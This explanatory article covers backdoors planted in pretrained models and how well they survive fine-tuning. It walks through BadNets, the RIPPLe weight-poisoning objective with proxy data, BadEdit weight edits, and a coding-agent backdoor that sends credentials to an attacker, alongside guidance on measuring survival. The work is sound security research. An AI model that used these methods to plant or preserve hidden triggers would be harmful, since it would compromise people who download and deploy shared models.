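# Backdoors in pretrained models that survive fine-tuning

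## Pretrained models, fine-tuning and backdoors

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that somebody planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other input the model works as advertised. The risk arises whenever one party trains a model and another uses it, which is now the usual arrangement. A company or university trains a large general-purpose model at great expense and publishes it. Other people download it and train it a little further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removes some backdoors but leaves others intact. For some years many researchers expected it to remove backdoors, because it changes the numbers in the model that store them.

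### From published model to working classifier

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a text encoder, a network that turns a passage of text into vectors (lists of numbers) that capture some of its meaning. Backdoor researchers have often used BERT in their experiments since then, and it is simple enough to serve as the example here.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Each token has its own row in a table, and that row, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, is the token's word embedding. The embeddings then pass through twelve layers in turn. Each layer lets the positions in the text influence one another, so "bank" ends up with a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". BERT also puts a special marker, which stands for no word, at the start of every input. The vector that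 the last layer produces at the marker's position is the output representation, which serves as a summary of the whole passage.

The table and the layers hold about 110 million adjustable numbers, the weights. Pretraining sets them. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, hides most of those, and has the network guess what stood there; a side exercise has it judge whether two sentences really followed each other in the source. BERT's makers did this over some 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. A loss measures how bad each guess is. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training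 moves all the weights a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate. After enough of these steps the makers save the weights to a file and publish it. That file is a checkpoint.

Suppose a user wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The published checkpoint cannot do this downstream task yet, so the user adds a head to the encoder. The head is a new output layer that turns the output representation into one score per label, and the scores into probabilities. With two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, the head has 1,536 weights, the only new weights in the network. The user then trains on labelled reviews with the same kind of loss as before. When the classifier gets a review wrong, the gradient runs from the head back through all twelve layers to the embeddings of the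 tokens in that review, and any weight on that path may change.

Fine-tuning takes very little computing. Devlin and colleagues report that any result in their paper can be reproduced from the published checkpoint in no more than an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, or a few hours on a graphics card. On SST-2, a standard set of 67,000 labelled examples from film reviews, their recipe of three passes in batches of 32 comes to roughly 6,300 steps. Such short training explains why so many people fine-tune published models. It also means that the weights have little chance to move far from their published values.

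### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought backdoors into deep learning. The attacker adds triggered images with false labels to the training data and retrains the network, which puts the backdoor in the weights and leaves the architecture unchanged. The paper started from a different design, in which a second network runs beside an ordinary one, detects the trigger and overrides the answer. An attacker couldn't use that design because the user normally specifies the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) and would notice an extra network.

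Their first trials used handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. Error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and on triggered images the networks failed to give the attacker's chosen answer at most 0.09% of the time. The better-known trial used American traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three versions of the network each misclassified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their accuracy on unmarked signs stayed between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a network without the backdoor. The team also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

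These experiments already use the two measurements that nearly all later work relies on. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and the attacker needs it to stay high because users test a model before they adopt it. Those tests can't reveal the backdoor if they contain only ordinary inputs.

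For the film-review classifier, the attacker might choose a rare, meaningless string of letters as the trigger and "positive" as the target. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, ran this attack on BERT and reported ASR as the "label flip rate". They counted only negative reviews, because a positive review classified as positive doesn't show that the trigger worked. A clean model scored 4.2% on this measure through ordinary mistakes, so an ASR of a few per cent is not evidence of a backdoor.

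Gu and colleagues also ran an early test of what happens when somebody retrains a backdoored model for another purpose. A simulated user took the American sign network and adapted it to five classes of Swedish signs, using clean Swedish images only. The adapted network got 74.9% of clean images right and 61.6% of stickered ones. An honest network that went through the same adaptation dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2% when the sticker appeared, so most of the damage came from the backdoor. (The 25% drop in the paper's abstract belongs to a strengthened version, in which the attackers amplified the neurons that respond to the sticker and gave up some clean accuracy in return.)

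This is real but fairly weak evidence that a backdoor can survive retraining. The sticker caused the Swedish network to make more mistakes, but didn't steer it to an answer the attacker chose. The simulated user also retrained only the last three layers, from scratch, and left unchanged the earlier layers that had learned to recognise the sticker. It is much harder for an attacker to make a backdoor survive when the user retrains every layer.

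### What the attacker controls and what the user controls

The attacker controls the weights until release. Kurita and colleagues point out that distributing them need not be difficult, since the attacker can pose as a mirror site for a well-known model or offer a version supposedly suited to a specialized field. After release, the attacker does nothing more until the fine-tuned model is in use, and then triggers the backdoor by submitting a review containing an unusual string or putting a sticker on a sign.

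Everything in between belongs to the user, who chooses the data, the learning rate, the length of training and which weights to train at all. Kurita and colleagues write FT(θ) for whatever weights come out of the user's fine-tuning when it starts from θ. The attacker looks for starting weights that make

L_P(FT(θ))

as small as possible, where L_P is the backdoor's own loss: it is low when triggered inputs produce the target answer. At the same time the fine-tuned model must do about as well on clean data as it would have done from an honest checkpoint. The difficulty is that the attacker has to optimise through FT without being able to run it.

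An attacker who lacks the user's fine-tuning data can approximate it with proxy data, such as public reviews from another website in place of the user's reviews. The publisher of a model can also influence how users fine-tune it without controlling the process. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) observe that instructions released with a model often recommend which layers to leave unchanged, and their attacker relies on the user to follow that advice.

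Gu and colleagues found that the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, offered little protection against backdoored models. Twenty-two entries had no checksum (a short code used to verify that a downloaded file is the right one). One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Even a matching checksum shows only that the file is the one the publisher posted, so it does not protect users if the publisher is the attacker.

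In a different attack, the attacker slips triggered examples into the reviews that the user collects. The user's own training then teaches the model the backdoor, so no earlier backdoor has to survive fine-tuning. The two attacks are easy to confuse because attackers who publish checkpoints generally plant their backdoors with poisoned data too, but they do so on their own machines before release. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also treats tampering with training data and direct access to weights as separate kinds of access.

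Malicious code in a model file is a related but separate threat. Some file formats for weights can carry a program that runs when the user opens the file. A scanner can look for such a program, and a format that stores only numbers rules it out. Neither precaution helps against a backdoor in the weights, because that backdoor consists only of numbers.

### Ways of adapting a model

The film-review user updated every weight in the network, which is called full fine-tuning. Other methods require less compute. An adaptation regime covers the user's choice of which weights to train, by what method, on how much data and for how long.

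Training only the head takes the least compute. The encoder, which turns text or images into vectors, stays as the publisher left it. According to Yao and colleagues, Google's and Facebook's tutorials on adapting models recommended this approach. A user with more data may freeze only some of the layers, usually the early ones, and train the rest.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds to selected weight matrices a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. A 768 by 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, while the two thin matrices for a rank-8 correction have 12,288 in total. Adapter modules are small new layers that the user inserts between the existing ones. In prompt tuning, the user trains a handful of vectors that go in front of the input's embeddings, as if they were extra words. Prefix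 tuning also adds such vectors inside the layers.

People also share the add-ons themselves. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) puts the number of LoRA adapters on public model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face in the hundreds of thousands. Users merge them into a base model and often deploy the result after a quick check. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an adapter too, and if the user does no further training, the backdoor doesn't have to survive fine-tuning.

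Developers often train large language models in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers or actions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks backdoors through both stages in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The study split 9,094 records of software-engineering work by task so that the attacker never had the developer's data.

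The fine-tuning method affects whether a backdoor survives, and LoRA has a poor reputation for removing backdoors, as the title of *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) suggests.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The expectation that fine-tuning would remove a backdoor is based on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills quickly and drastically when they learn new ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) explains that training on a new task adjusts the weights to lower the new loss, which probably pushes them away from the values that suited the old task. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) showed that even a little training on new data ruined performance on the old data, contrary to a 1986 guess by Hinton and colleagues that the many small adjustments would mostly cancel out in their effect on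 the old task.

Van de Ven and colleagues note that the same network can learn both tasks if the examples are mixed together, so forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity. A backdoored checkpoint fits this pattern. The attacker typically trains on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, and the network learns both. The user then trains on clean examples alone, so the backdoor becomes an old task that is missing from the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concluded only that the network "may eventually" forget the backdoor. Yao and colleagues made the stronger claim that adapting a model would "completely" disrupt an ordinary backdoor, so they designed a different kind. Three years later, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) described backdoors as easy to defend against with fine-tuning or a modified version of it.

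But forgetting depends on the weights changing. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, preserved old skills by slowing learning on the weights that mattered most for them. A backdoor would persist in the same way if a user's training happened to leave its weights nearly unchanged. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) describes one such case. If a backdoored model already does its official task almost perfectly, further training on that task starts with a loss close to zero, so the weights hardly change and the backdoor stays. This argument is strongest for a user who keeps the model's original task. The film-review user starts with an untrained head and a high loss, so the gradients are larger.

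More fine-tuning does not always weaken a backdoor either. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a language model reveal the user's private fine-tuning data, and extraction improved steadily as fine-tuning went from one pass over the data to ten. This result may not apply to other backdoors, such as one that flips a model's classification of film reviews, because here each extra pass also helps the model memorise the data that the attacker wants to steal.

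Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a more general account in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat planting and removing a backdoor as tasks that a model learns in sequence, and build on earlier findings that a new task damages an old one more when the two are closely aligned. Removal then requires a task that aligns with the backdoor and is orthogonal to the clean task, meaning roughly that it does not disturb what the model has learned from the clean task. People choose ordinary fine-tuning data, such as film reviews, for other reasons, so it may or may not overlap with the backdoor enough to erase it.

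## What counts as surviving fine-tuning

A backdoor has survived fine-tuning when the user's finished model works about as well on clean inputs as one that started from honest weights, yet shows the attacker's behaviour on triggered inputs more often than that honest model does. Write θ_P for the attacker's published weights, θ_0 for the clean weights of the same model, and FT for one fine-tuning procedure that the tester applies to both. Then survival means

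Acc(FT(θ_P)) ≈ Acc(FT(θ_0)) and ASR(FT(θ_P)) > ASR(FT(θ_0))

where Acc is clean accuracy. The model that starts from θ_0 is the clean control. It gets the same training data, the same settings and the same triggered test inputs, so only the starting weights differ. The training data must also be free of the trigger. Triggered examples with correct labels would teach the model to ignore the trigger, and poisoned ones would plant a new backdoor.

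The accuracy condition rules out broken models. Kurita and colleagues attacked a spam filter and scored it by macro F1, which measures how completely and correctly the filter identifies each class, averaged over the two. A clean filter scored 99.0. After a BadNets-style attack and fine-tuning, the filter let through 97.1% of triggered spam but scored only 41.0. A filter that labeled every email legitimate would also score below 50 and let through all triggered spam, so the 97.1% is poor evidence that the trigger did anything. With RIPPLe, the team's method for reducing the conflict between poisoning and fine-tuning, the filter scored 98.8 but let through only 0.4% of triggered spam, the same as the clean filter. Neither backdoor survived, but one made with a strengthened version of RIPPLe did, since the filter let through 57.8% of triggered spam and still scored 98.8.

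Survival is less clear when the backdoor also makes the model much worse at ordinary tasks. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, a clean 30-billion-parameter coding model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks. Planting the backdoor cut that to 20, and after supervised fine-tuning the model solved 16. The backdoor still worked on 7% of triggered inputs, but a user who compared the model with the original would probably never deploy it.

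### Triggers that nobody planted

Some input patterns control a model that no attacker has touched. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short strings of words that push a model towards a chosen answer whatever text they accompany. They kept the weights fixed and solved

argmin over t_adv of E[ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

where t_adv is the trigger, t an ordinary input, f the model, ỹ the answer the attacker wants and E the average over a dataset. The search starts from a dummy string and repeatedly swaps in words that the gradient marks as likely to lower the loss. Three added words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, a single word turned 99.43% of the "follows" cases into "contradicts".

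As Kurita and colleagues point out, a backdoor attacker fixes the trigger and changes the weights, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples leaves the weights alone and changes the input. The results can look the same from the outside, and either attack can survive fine-tuning. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes small image changes computed using a clean pretrained encoder. The changed images still fooled the classifier after a user had fine-tuned the whole encoder on any of four image datasets.

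An adversarial trigger also works on a model fine-tuned from clean weights, while a planted trigger works only on one fine-tuned from the attacker's weights. Testing the trigger on a clean control therefore distinguishes them. Some attacks combine the two. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests BadNet-CE, which first searches for trigger words that already push the model towards the target answer and then trains the backdoor in. Part of its effect could come from the search alone. Measuring how much the planting added would require testing the same words on a clean model, and the paper reports no attack success rate for one.

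A backdoor inserted after fine-tuning also does not count as surviving it. Kurita and colleagues note that earlier weight-poisoning work, including BadNets, mostly altered the final weights that the victim would use. A high ASR in such an experiment shows that the backdoor works, but it is not evidence of survival, because no clean training took place between inserting the backdoor and testing it.

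### The clean model's error rate

Ordinary mistakes raise a clean model's attack success rate (ASR) more on some tasks than on others. Kurita and colleagues trained BERT to recognise toxic posts and inserted trigger words into toxic ones. A classifier with no backdoor misclassified 7.3% of them as harmless. This rate rose to 13.9% when the team fine-tuned with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so an ASR of 14% in this setting would not be evidence of a backdoor. The weakest attack in the same setting reached 49.6%, about 36 percentage points above the control, so the backdoor had clearly survived.

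Some of their film-review results in the same harsher setting are less clear. The clean classifier flipped 6.3% of triggered negative reviews, while one poisoned classifier with nearly normal accuracy flipped 10.3%. The four-point difference might be a faint remnant of the backdoor or chance variation between two training runs. Several runs of each model would be needed to tell.

The base rate, or how often a clean model shows the target behaviour, depends on the behaviour as well as the task. A clean model will sometimes call a toxic post harmless, but it is very unlikely to produce a command that uploads a password file to one particular address. For a target that specific, even a few successes in a hundred are strong evidence that the backdoor survived. Reported base rates also vary. *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.00% for a clean language model fine-tuned on film reviews,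 where Kurita and colleagues found 4.2% for BERT. Language models make errors on this task, so the two teams may have counted ordinary errors differently.

### Persistence ratio and attack strength

Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning divided by the ASR at release. This persistence ratio shows how much fine-tuning weakened a backdoor, but does not measure how well the backdoor originally worked.

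BadEdit, the clearest example, computes a direct change to a small part of the weights instead of training on poisoned data. It treats the feed-forward network inside a layer as a memory in which one internal vector, the key, retrieves another, the value. It looks for a change that makes the trigger's keys retrieve values leading to the attacker's answer, while other keys still retrieve roughly what they did before. The attacker needs only 15 examples. Li and colleagues tried it on two older language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with "negative" as the target answer for film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on the entire clean training set. Cui and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and also fine-tuned it on clean film reviews.

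| Attack and model | Clean control | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit, GPT2-XL | 0.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BadEdit, GPT-J | 0.13% | 100% | 89.3% | 89% |
| BadNets-style, GPT2-XL | 0.00% | 73.7% | 22.2% | 30% |
| BadEdit, Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 53% | 54% | 102% |
| BadNet-CE, Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 100% | 4% | 4% |

The GPT rows come from Li and colleagues and the Qwen rows from Cui and colleagues, who report the 102% ratio as 100%. After further training on mathematics and programming, with some clean film reviews mixed in, BadEdit on Qwen had an ASR of 52%, a ratio of 98%. That ratio indicates almost perfect persistence, but the attack was weak both before and after the training. P-Trojan, the attack that Cui and colleagues propose, has the same reported ratio of 100% on this model after training on clean film reviews, but its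 ASR is 100%.

Even "weak" may overstate how well BadEdit survived fine-tuning here. Cui and colleagues say they followed its original set-up, in which the target is "negative", and they define ASR over triggered inputs without excluding reviews that were already negative. Roughly half of the reviews in this dataset are negative. If the test included them, a clean classifier that ignored the trigger would score about 50%. BadEdit scored about the same after fine-tuning, between 48% and 55% on all three models in the study. Reporting the clean control's ASR would settle this, but a ratio would not, because a model with no backdoor has a ratio near 100% whenever its ordinary error rate stays the same.

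A low ratio can also wrongly suggest that a backdoor is nearly gone. On Qwen, BadNet-CE's ratio fell to 4% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews, but rose to 17% after training on mathematics and programming.

### When the trigger causes a different error

After fine-tuning, a trigger may still affect the model but no longer produce the answer the attacker wanted. This hardly matters when there are only two labels, because any wrong answer is the target, but it does matter when the model must distinguish five kinds of traffic sign or four kinds of news story. The BadNets experiment with Swedish traffic signs is an example.

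If a backdoor still causes errors after fine-tuning but doesn't produce the attacker's chosen answer, it has survived only if the attacker just wanted the classifier to fail. Several teams apply a stricter standard and require a particular output. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), which concerns adversarial images rather than planted backdoors, counts a changed prediction as a success only if it is the expected label. In their question-answering experiments, Wallace and colleagues required the model's answer to match the target exactly. The coding-agent study required a command with the right file and destination, so mentioning the upload in prose didn't count.

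The stricter count, the rate at which triggered inputs get the attacker's target label, is the better default because a nonsense string in the middle of a sentence can confuse even a classifier with no backdoor. But a tester who reports only this target rate may miss a trigger that now reliably produces some other label. This matters when the attacker never knew the user's labels and planned to find out later which one the trigger produces. Reporting accuracy on triggered inputs alongside the target rate covers both possibilities.

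### Repeated attempts

A low ASR can still be dangerous if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) on a 7-billion-parameter coding agent from 100% to 20%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. One success may be enough, because the backdoor makes the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker.

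By the same calculation, a clean toxicity classifier with a 13.9% error rate would let through at least one of ten toxic posts about 78% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore make a low ASR alarming only when the clean control's error rate is much lower.

Independence is a strong assumption, and the agent experiment gives reasons to doubt it. The researchers inserted the trigger at 100 points in different software tasks and had the model continue once from each. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the same input should give the same output. The 20% therefore means that the trigger worked in 20 of the 100 situations, and repeating the same attempt in any of the other 80 would fail again.

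Suppose instead that the trigger works 80% of the time in a quarter of companies' codebases and never in the rest. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts against a randomly chosen company succeeds is only about 25%. However the success rate varies between targets, if it averages 20% and attempts on any one target are independent, this chance is at most 89%, and it equals 89% only if every target has the same rate.

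The trigger's placement also matters. In the same fine-tuned agent, the trigger worked less often at the first possible position in the task than at a random one, succeeding only 2% of the time. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of at least one success. In an earlier experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data overlapped slightly, the first position worked better than random ones, at 51% compared with 40%. An attacker who can learn which placements work, and change them after each failure, could do better than a calculation that assumes independent attempts. But each failure also leaves the trigger where somebody might notice it.

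### What a sound test reports

A sound test of survival reports the attack success rate for a clean control model, for the backdoored model at release, and for the backdoored model after fine-tuning. It also reports clean accuracy, false activations, the number of trials and the training settings.

False activations are cases where the model shows the attacker's behaviour without the trigger. If they are common, a high ASR is weak evidence that the backdoor survived. Removing one part of the agent attack's training objective made the released model issue the theft command on 99% of clean inputs. Such a model no longer has a useful backdoor, because the behaviour doesn't depend on a secret trigger and the first user would see it. Clean accuracy can miss rarer false activations, particularly if few benchmark inputs set them off.

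Small differences are less reliable when they come from fewer trials. Twenty successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 29%, which means the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is between 75% and 97%. The agent study also found no false activations in 100 clean inputs, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, false activations could expose the backdoor in an agent that takes thousands of steps a day. Cui and colleagues give every ASR as a whole percentage and don't state the number of test inputs. If there were 100, the difference between BadEdit's 53% and 54% would be one review.

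Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning settings and on when the tester stops. Kurita and colleagues tested an attack that flipped the classification of every triggered film review after ordinary fine-tuning. When they raised only the user's learning rate, the flip rate fell to 65%. In the agent study, the attack success rate went up and down during supervised fine-tuning, so a measurement a few hundred steps earlier or later could have given a different number.

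## Why clean training erases some backdoors and spares others

Ordinary fine-tuning erases many backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), fine-tuning that imitated safety training cut the attack success rate (ASR) to nearly zero in the open language model Pythia-6.9B. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 training examples brought it below 30%. Other backdoors still work every time after fine-tuning on clean data. Much of the difference depends on whether the changes that improve the model on the user's task also damage the backdoor, which an attacker can influence before releasing the model.

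### How one clean step changes a backdoor

In Kurita and colleagues' formulation, the attacker tries to minimise L_P(FT(θ)), the backdoor's loss after the user's fine-tuning. But fine-tuning searches for weights that minimise the user's own loss, L_FT, so the attacker faces one optimisation problem nested inside another, which ordinary gradient descent can't solve directly. The simplest approach, used in BadNets-style poisoning, is to ignore the fine-tuning and minimise L_P(θ) before release. Kurita and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may then overwrite the backdoor, and that training on poisoned data may damage the pretrained abilities the user wanted.

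A single fine-tuning step is enough to see how overwriting works. The step moves the weights by −η∇L_FT(θ_P), where η is the learning rate. Multiply each entry of the backdoor's gradient, ∇L_P(θ_P), by the distance that its weight moves, add the results, and you have the approximate change in the backdoor's loss:

L_P(θ_P − η∇L_FT(θ_P)) − L_P(θ_P) ≈ −η ∇L_P(θ_P) · ∇L_FT(θ_P)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The approximation is first-order, meaning it leaves out terms in η² and higher powers, which are tiny if the step is small enough.

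Suppose the network has only two weights, the backdoor's gradient is (1, 0), the fine-tuning gradient is (−0.5, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1. A fine-tuning step raises the first weight by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.1. The inner product of the gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. This increase comes entirely from the change to the first weight, which the step made only to reduce the fine-tuning loss.

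If the fine-tuning gradient were (0.5, 1) instead, the same step would lower the backdoor's loss by 0.05, and the user would unknowingly strengthen the backdoor. If it were (0, 1), the two gradients would be orthogonal (perpendicular), and the first-order change in the backdoor's loss would be zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified such orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. It might be common because two unrelated gradients in a network with 110 million weights will usually be close to orthogonal, and because training on reviews without the trigger should barely change weights that respond only to the trigger.

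A rise in loss doesn't immediately lower the ASR. With two labels, the classifier gives the attacker's answer as long as that answer's probability is above one half, which means a loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) below about 0.69. If the loss on a triggered review starts near zero and rises by 0.05 per step, the label flips back after 14 steps. If it starts at 0.6, the label flips back after two. Both backdoors have an ASR of 100% at release, but the first survives many more steps of training.

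Research on forgetting seems to disagree about whether similarity between tasks helps or hurts. Zhu and colleagues build on the finding that closely aligned tasks interfere more, while Cui and colleagues cite work in which a network is less likely to forget an old task if the new one resembles it. The inner product may explain how both could be right. Two tasks that depend on the same directions in weight space will affect each other strongly, and the sign of the inner product determines whether the effect is harmful. Training a model to label triggered reviews correctly pushes much the same weights as the backdoor uses in the opposite direction, so it should remove the backdoor well. Training on clean reviews may push them in the same direction, the opposite direction or hardly at all.

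### RIPPLe and proxy data

Kurita and colleagues turned the first-order formula into an attack, Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, or RIPPLe. Before release, the attacker trains the weights to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

where λ sets the strength of the second term. That term is a penalty for conflict. With the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) it equals 0.5λ, and with (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) it is zero. RIPPLe gives no extra credit for a positive inner product, so it looks for a backdoor that clean training leaves alone and doesn't ask for one that clean training reinforces. Minimising the penalty exactly would require second derivatives of both losses. The team treated the fine-tuning gradient as a constant at each step instead, and preliminary experiments showed no loss of performance.

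The attacker usually doesn't have the user's data and so can't compute ∇L_FT. RIPPLe replaces it with the gradient on proxy data from a similar task. This can work because the penalty needs only a rough estimate of the user's gradient. If the true gradient is (−0.5, 1) and the proxy's is (−0.3, 1.2), both conflict with a backdoor gradient of (1, 0), and reducing one conflict probably reduces the other. A film-review classifier and a restaurant-review classifier both have to learn which words express approval, so their gradients probably have something in common. But a proxy gradient of (0.1, 1) would not reveal the conflict, and the attacker can't check for this without the user's data.

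### Film reviews, toxic posts and spam

The experiments used BERT, and the simulated user trained every weight for three passes over clean data. The attacker's training set had the trigger in half of its examples. At test time, the team scaled the number of rare trigger words to the average length of the texts, putting one into each film review (about 11 words), three into each toxic post (about 32) and 30 into each email (about 328).

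For film reviews, the user fine-tuned on SST-2. The attacker had either SST-2 or a proxy dataset: IMDb film reviews, Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, or Amazon product reviews. Each cell below gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning, with clean accuracy in brackets. In the "fast" columns, the user trained with a higher learning rate and smaller batches.

| Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Plain poisoning, fast | RIPPLe, fast |
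|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 itself | 100% (91.5%) | 100% (93.1%) | 39.5% (89.5%) | 50.5% (90.2%) |
| IMDb | 14.5% (83.1%) | 99.8% (92.7%) | 10.3% (76.6%) | 29.6% (89.8%) |
| Yelp | 100% (90.8%) | 100% (92.4%) | 25.5% (87.0%) | 14.3% (91.3%) |
| Amazon | 100% (91.4%) | 100% (92.2%) | 14.7% (82.3%) | 10.3% (90.4%) |

A clean control had an attack success rate (ASR) of 4.2% and an accuracy of 92.9% at the usual settings. RIPPLe's largest advantage was with IMDb as the proxy dataset, where its ASR was 99.8%, against 14.5% for plain poisoning. With the other three datasets, plain poisoning survived just as well as RIPPLe and lowered accuracy by only one or two points. IMDb is the proxy closest in subject to SST-2, so a topic mismatch can't explain why plain poisoning failed there. The fine-tuned model also lost almost ten points of clean accuracy, which suggests that the poisoning damaged the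 pretrained network more generally.

Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review tests on XLNet, another pretrained text model. Plain poisoning scored 94.9% with IMDb but only 50.5% with Yelp, while RIPPLe stayed above 97% with every dataset on both models. RIPPLe's advantage at ordinary settings is therefore mostly reliability, which matters to an attacker who gets only one release. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the team tuned both attacks on IMDb and, if the paper's list of settings is right, trained RIPPLe for four times as many steps.

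The attacks were somewhat less effective on toxic posts. With the user's own data, plain poisoning reached 99.2% and RIPPLe 100%, compared with 7.3% for a clean classifier. With proxy data from a public comment-moderation contest (Jigsaw), plain poisoning reached 74.2% and RIPPLe 80.4%. With proxy data from Twitter, the figures were 79.5% and 87.1%. RIPPLe therefore added only six to eight points with proxy data, and less than one point with the user's own data, where plain poisoning was already close to 100%.

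Neither plain poisoning nor RIPPLe worked on spam detection. Even when the attacker had the user's emails, plain poisoning ruined the filter and RIPPLe's backdoor disappeared. With a different email collection, Lingspam, as the proxy, RIPPLe let through 24.5% of triggered spam, but the filter's macro F1 fell from a normal 99.0 to 68.1, which a user would surely notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains too many obvious signs, such as repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. The backdoor would have to override all of them, while clean training keeps teaching the filter to rely on them. The penalty's effect fits this explanation. At the strength used for the other tasks, it prevented the model from learning the backdoor at all, and the team had to weaken it by a factor of 10,000. There may have been hardly any nearby weights that supported both the backdoor and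 accurate spam filtering.

### Faster fine-tuning

In the "fast" columns of the table, the user's learning rate is 2.5 times higher and each batch contains 8 examples instead of 32. Every backdoor lost about half its ASR or more, except plain poisoning with IMDb, whose ASR was already low. RIPPLe did better than plain poisoning when the dataset was SST-2 or IMDb and worse when it was Yelp or Amazon. Some of plain poisoning's apparent lead may be ordinary error, since its Amazon model got almost 18% of clean reviews wrong. RIPPLe's penalty, which only prevents conflict at the released weights, gave little protection at these faster settings.

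The treatment also makes clean models less accurate. A clean BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9% to 90.9%. On toxic posts its macro F1 fell only from 80.2 to 79.3, but the treatment was also much less effective there, and RIPPLe kept an ASR between 64% and 67%, against 13.9% for the clean control. With XLNet, the treatment essentially removed the backdoor on film reviews, where RIPPLe's ASR dropped to between 10.5% and 15.1%, about the same as the clean control's 12.9%. But the clean model's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 85.4%, a drop few users would accept from a routine precaution. On spam, the higher learning rate made training on clean data diverge, meaning that the loss grew instead of shrinking.

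Kurita and colleagues attribute the effect to both the smaller batches and the higher learning rate, but their results suggest that the learning rate was mainly responsible. They varied the settings one at a time against a stronger attack, which combines RIPPLe with replacement embeddings for the trigger words (Embedding Surgery). Smaller batches alone left its ASR at 99.7%. The higher learning rate alone cut it to 65.0%, and both together cut it to 63.1%. The team also tested whether the attack failed merely because the attacker and the user had trained at different rates, but raising the attacker's rate to match didn't help. They conclude that fine-tuning at a rate close to the point where training diverges can be an effective countermeasure, although the stronger attack still had an ASR of at least 50% on film reviews afterward.

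The first-order formula alone does not explain this pattern. If each step damaged the backdoor slightly, in proportion to the learning rate, the total damage would depend on the rate times the number of steps. Batches of 8 mean four times as many steps over the same data, so they should have damaged the backdoor more than a rate 2.5 times higher, but they hardly damaged it.

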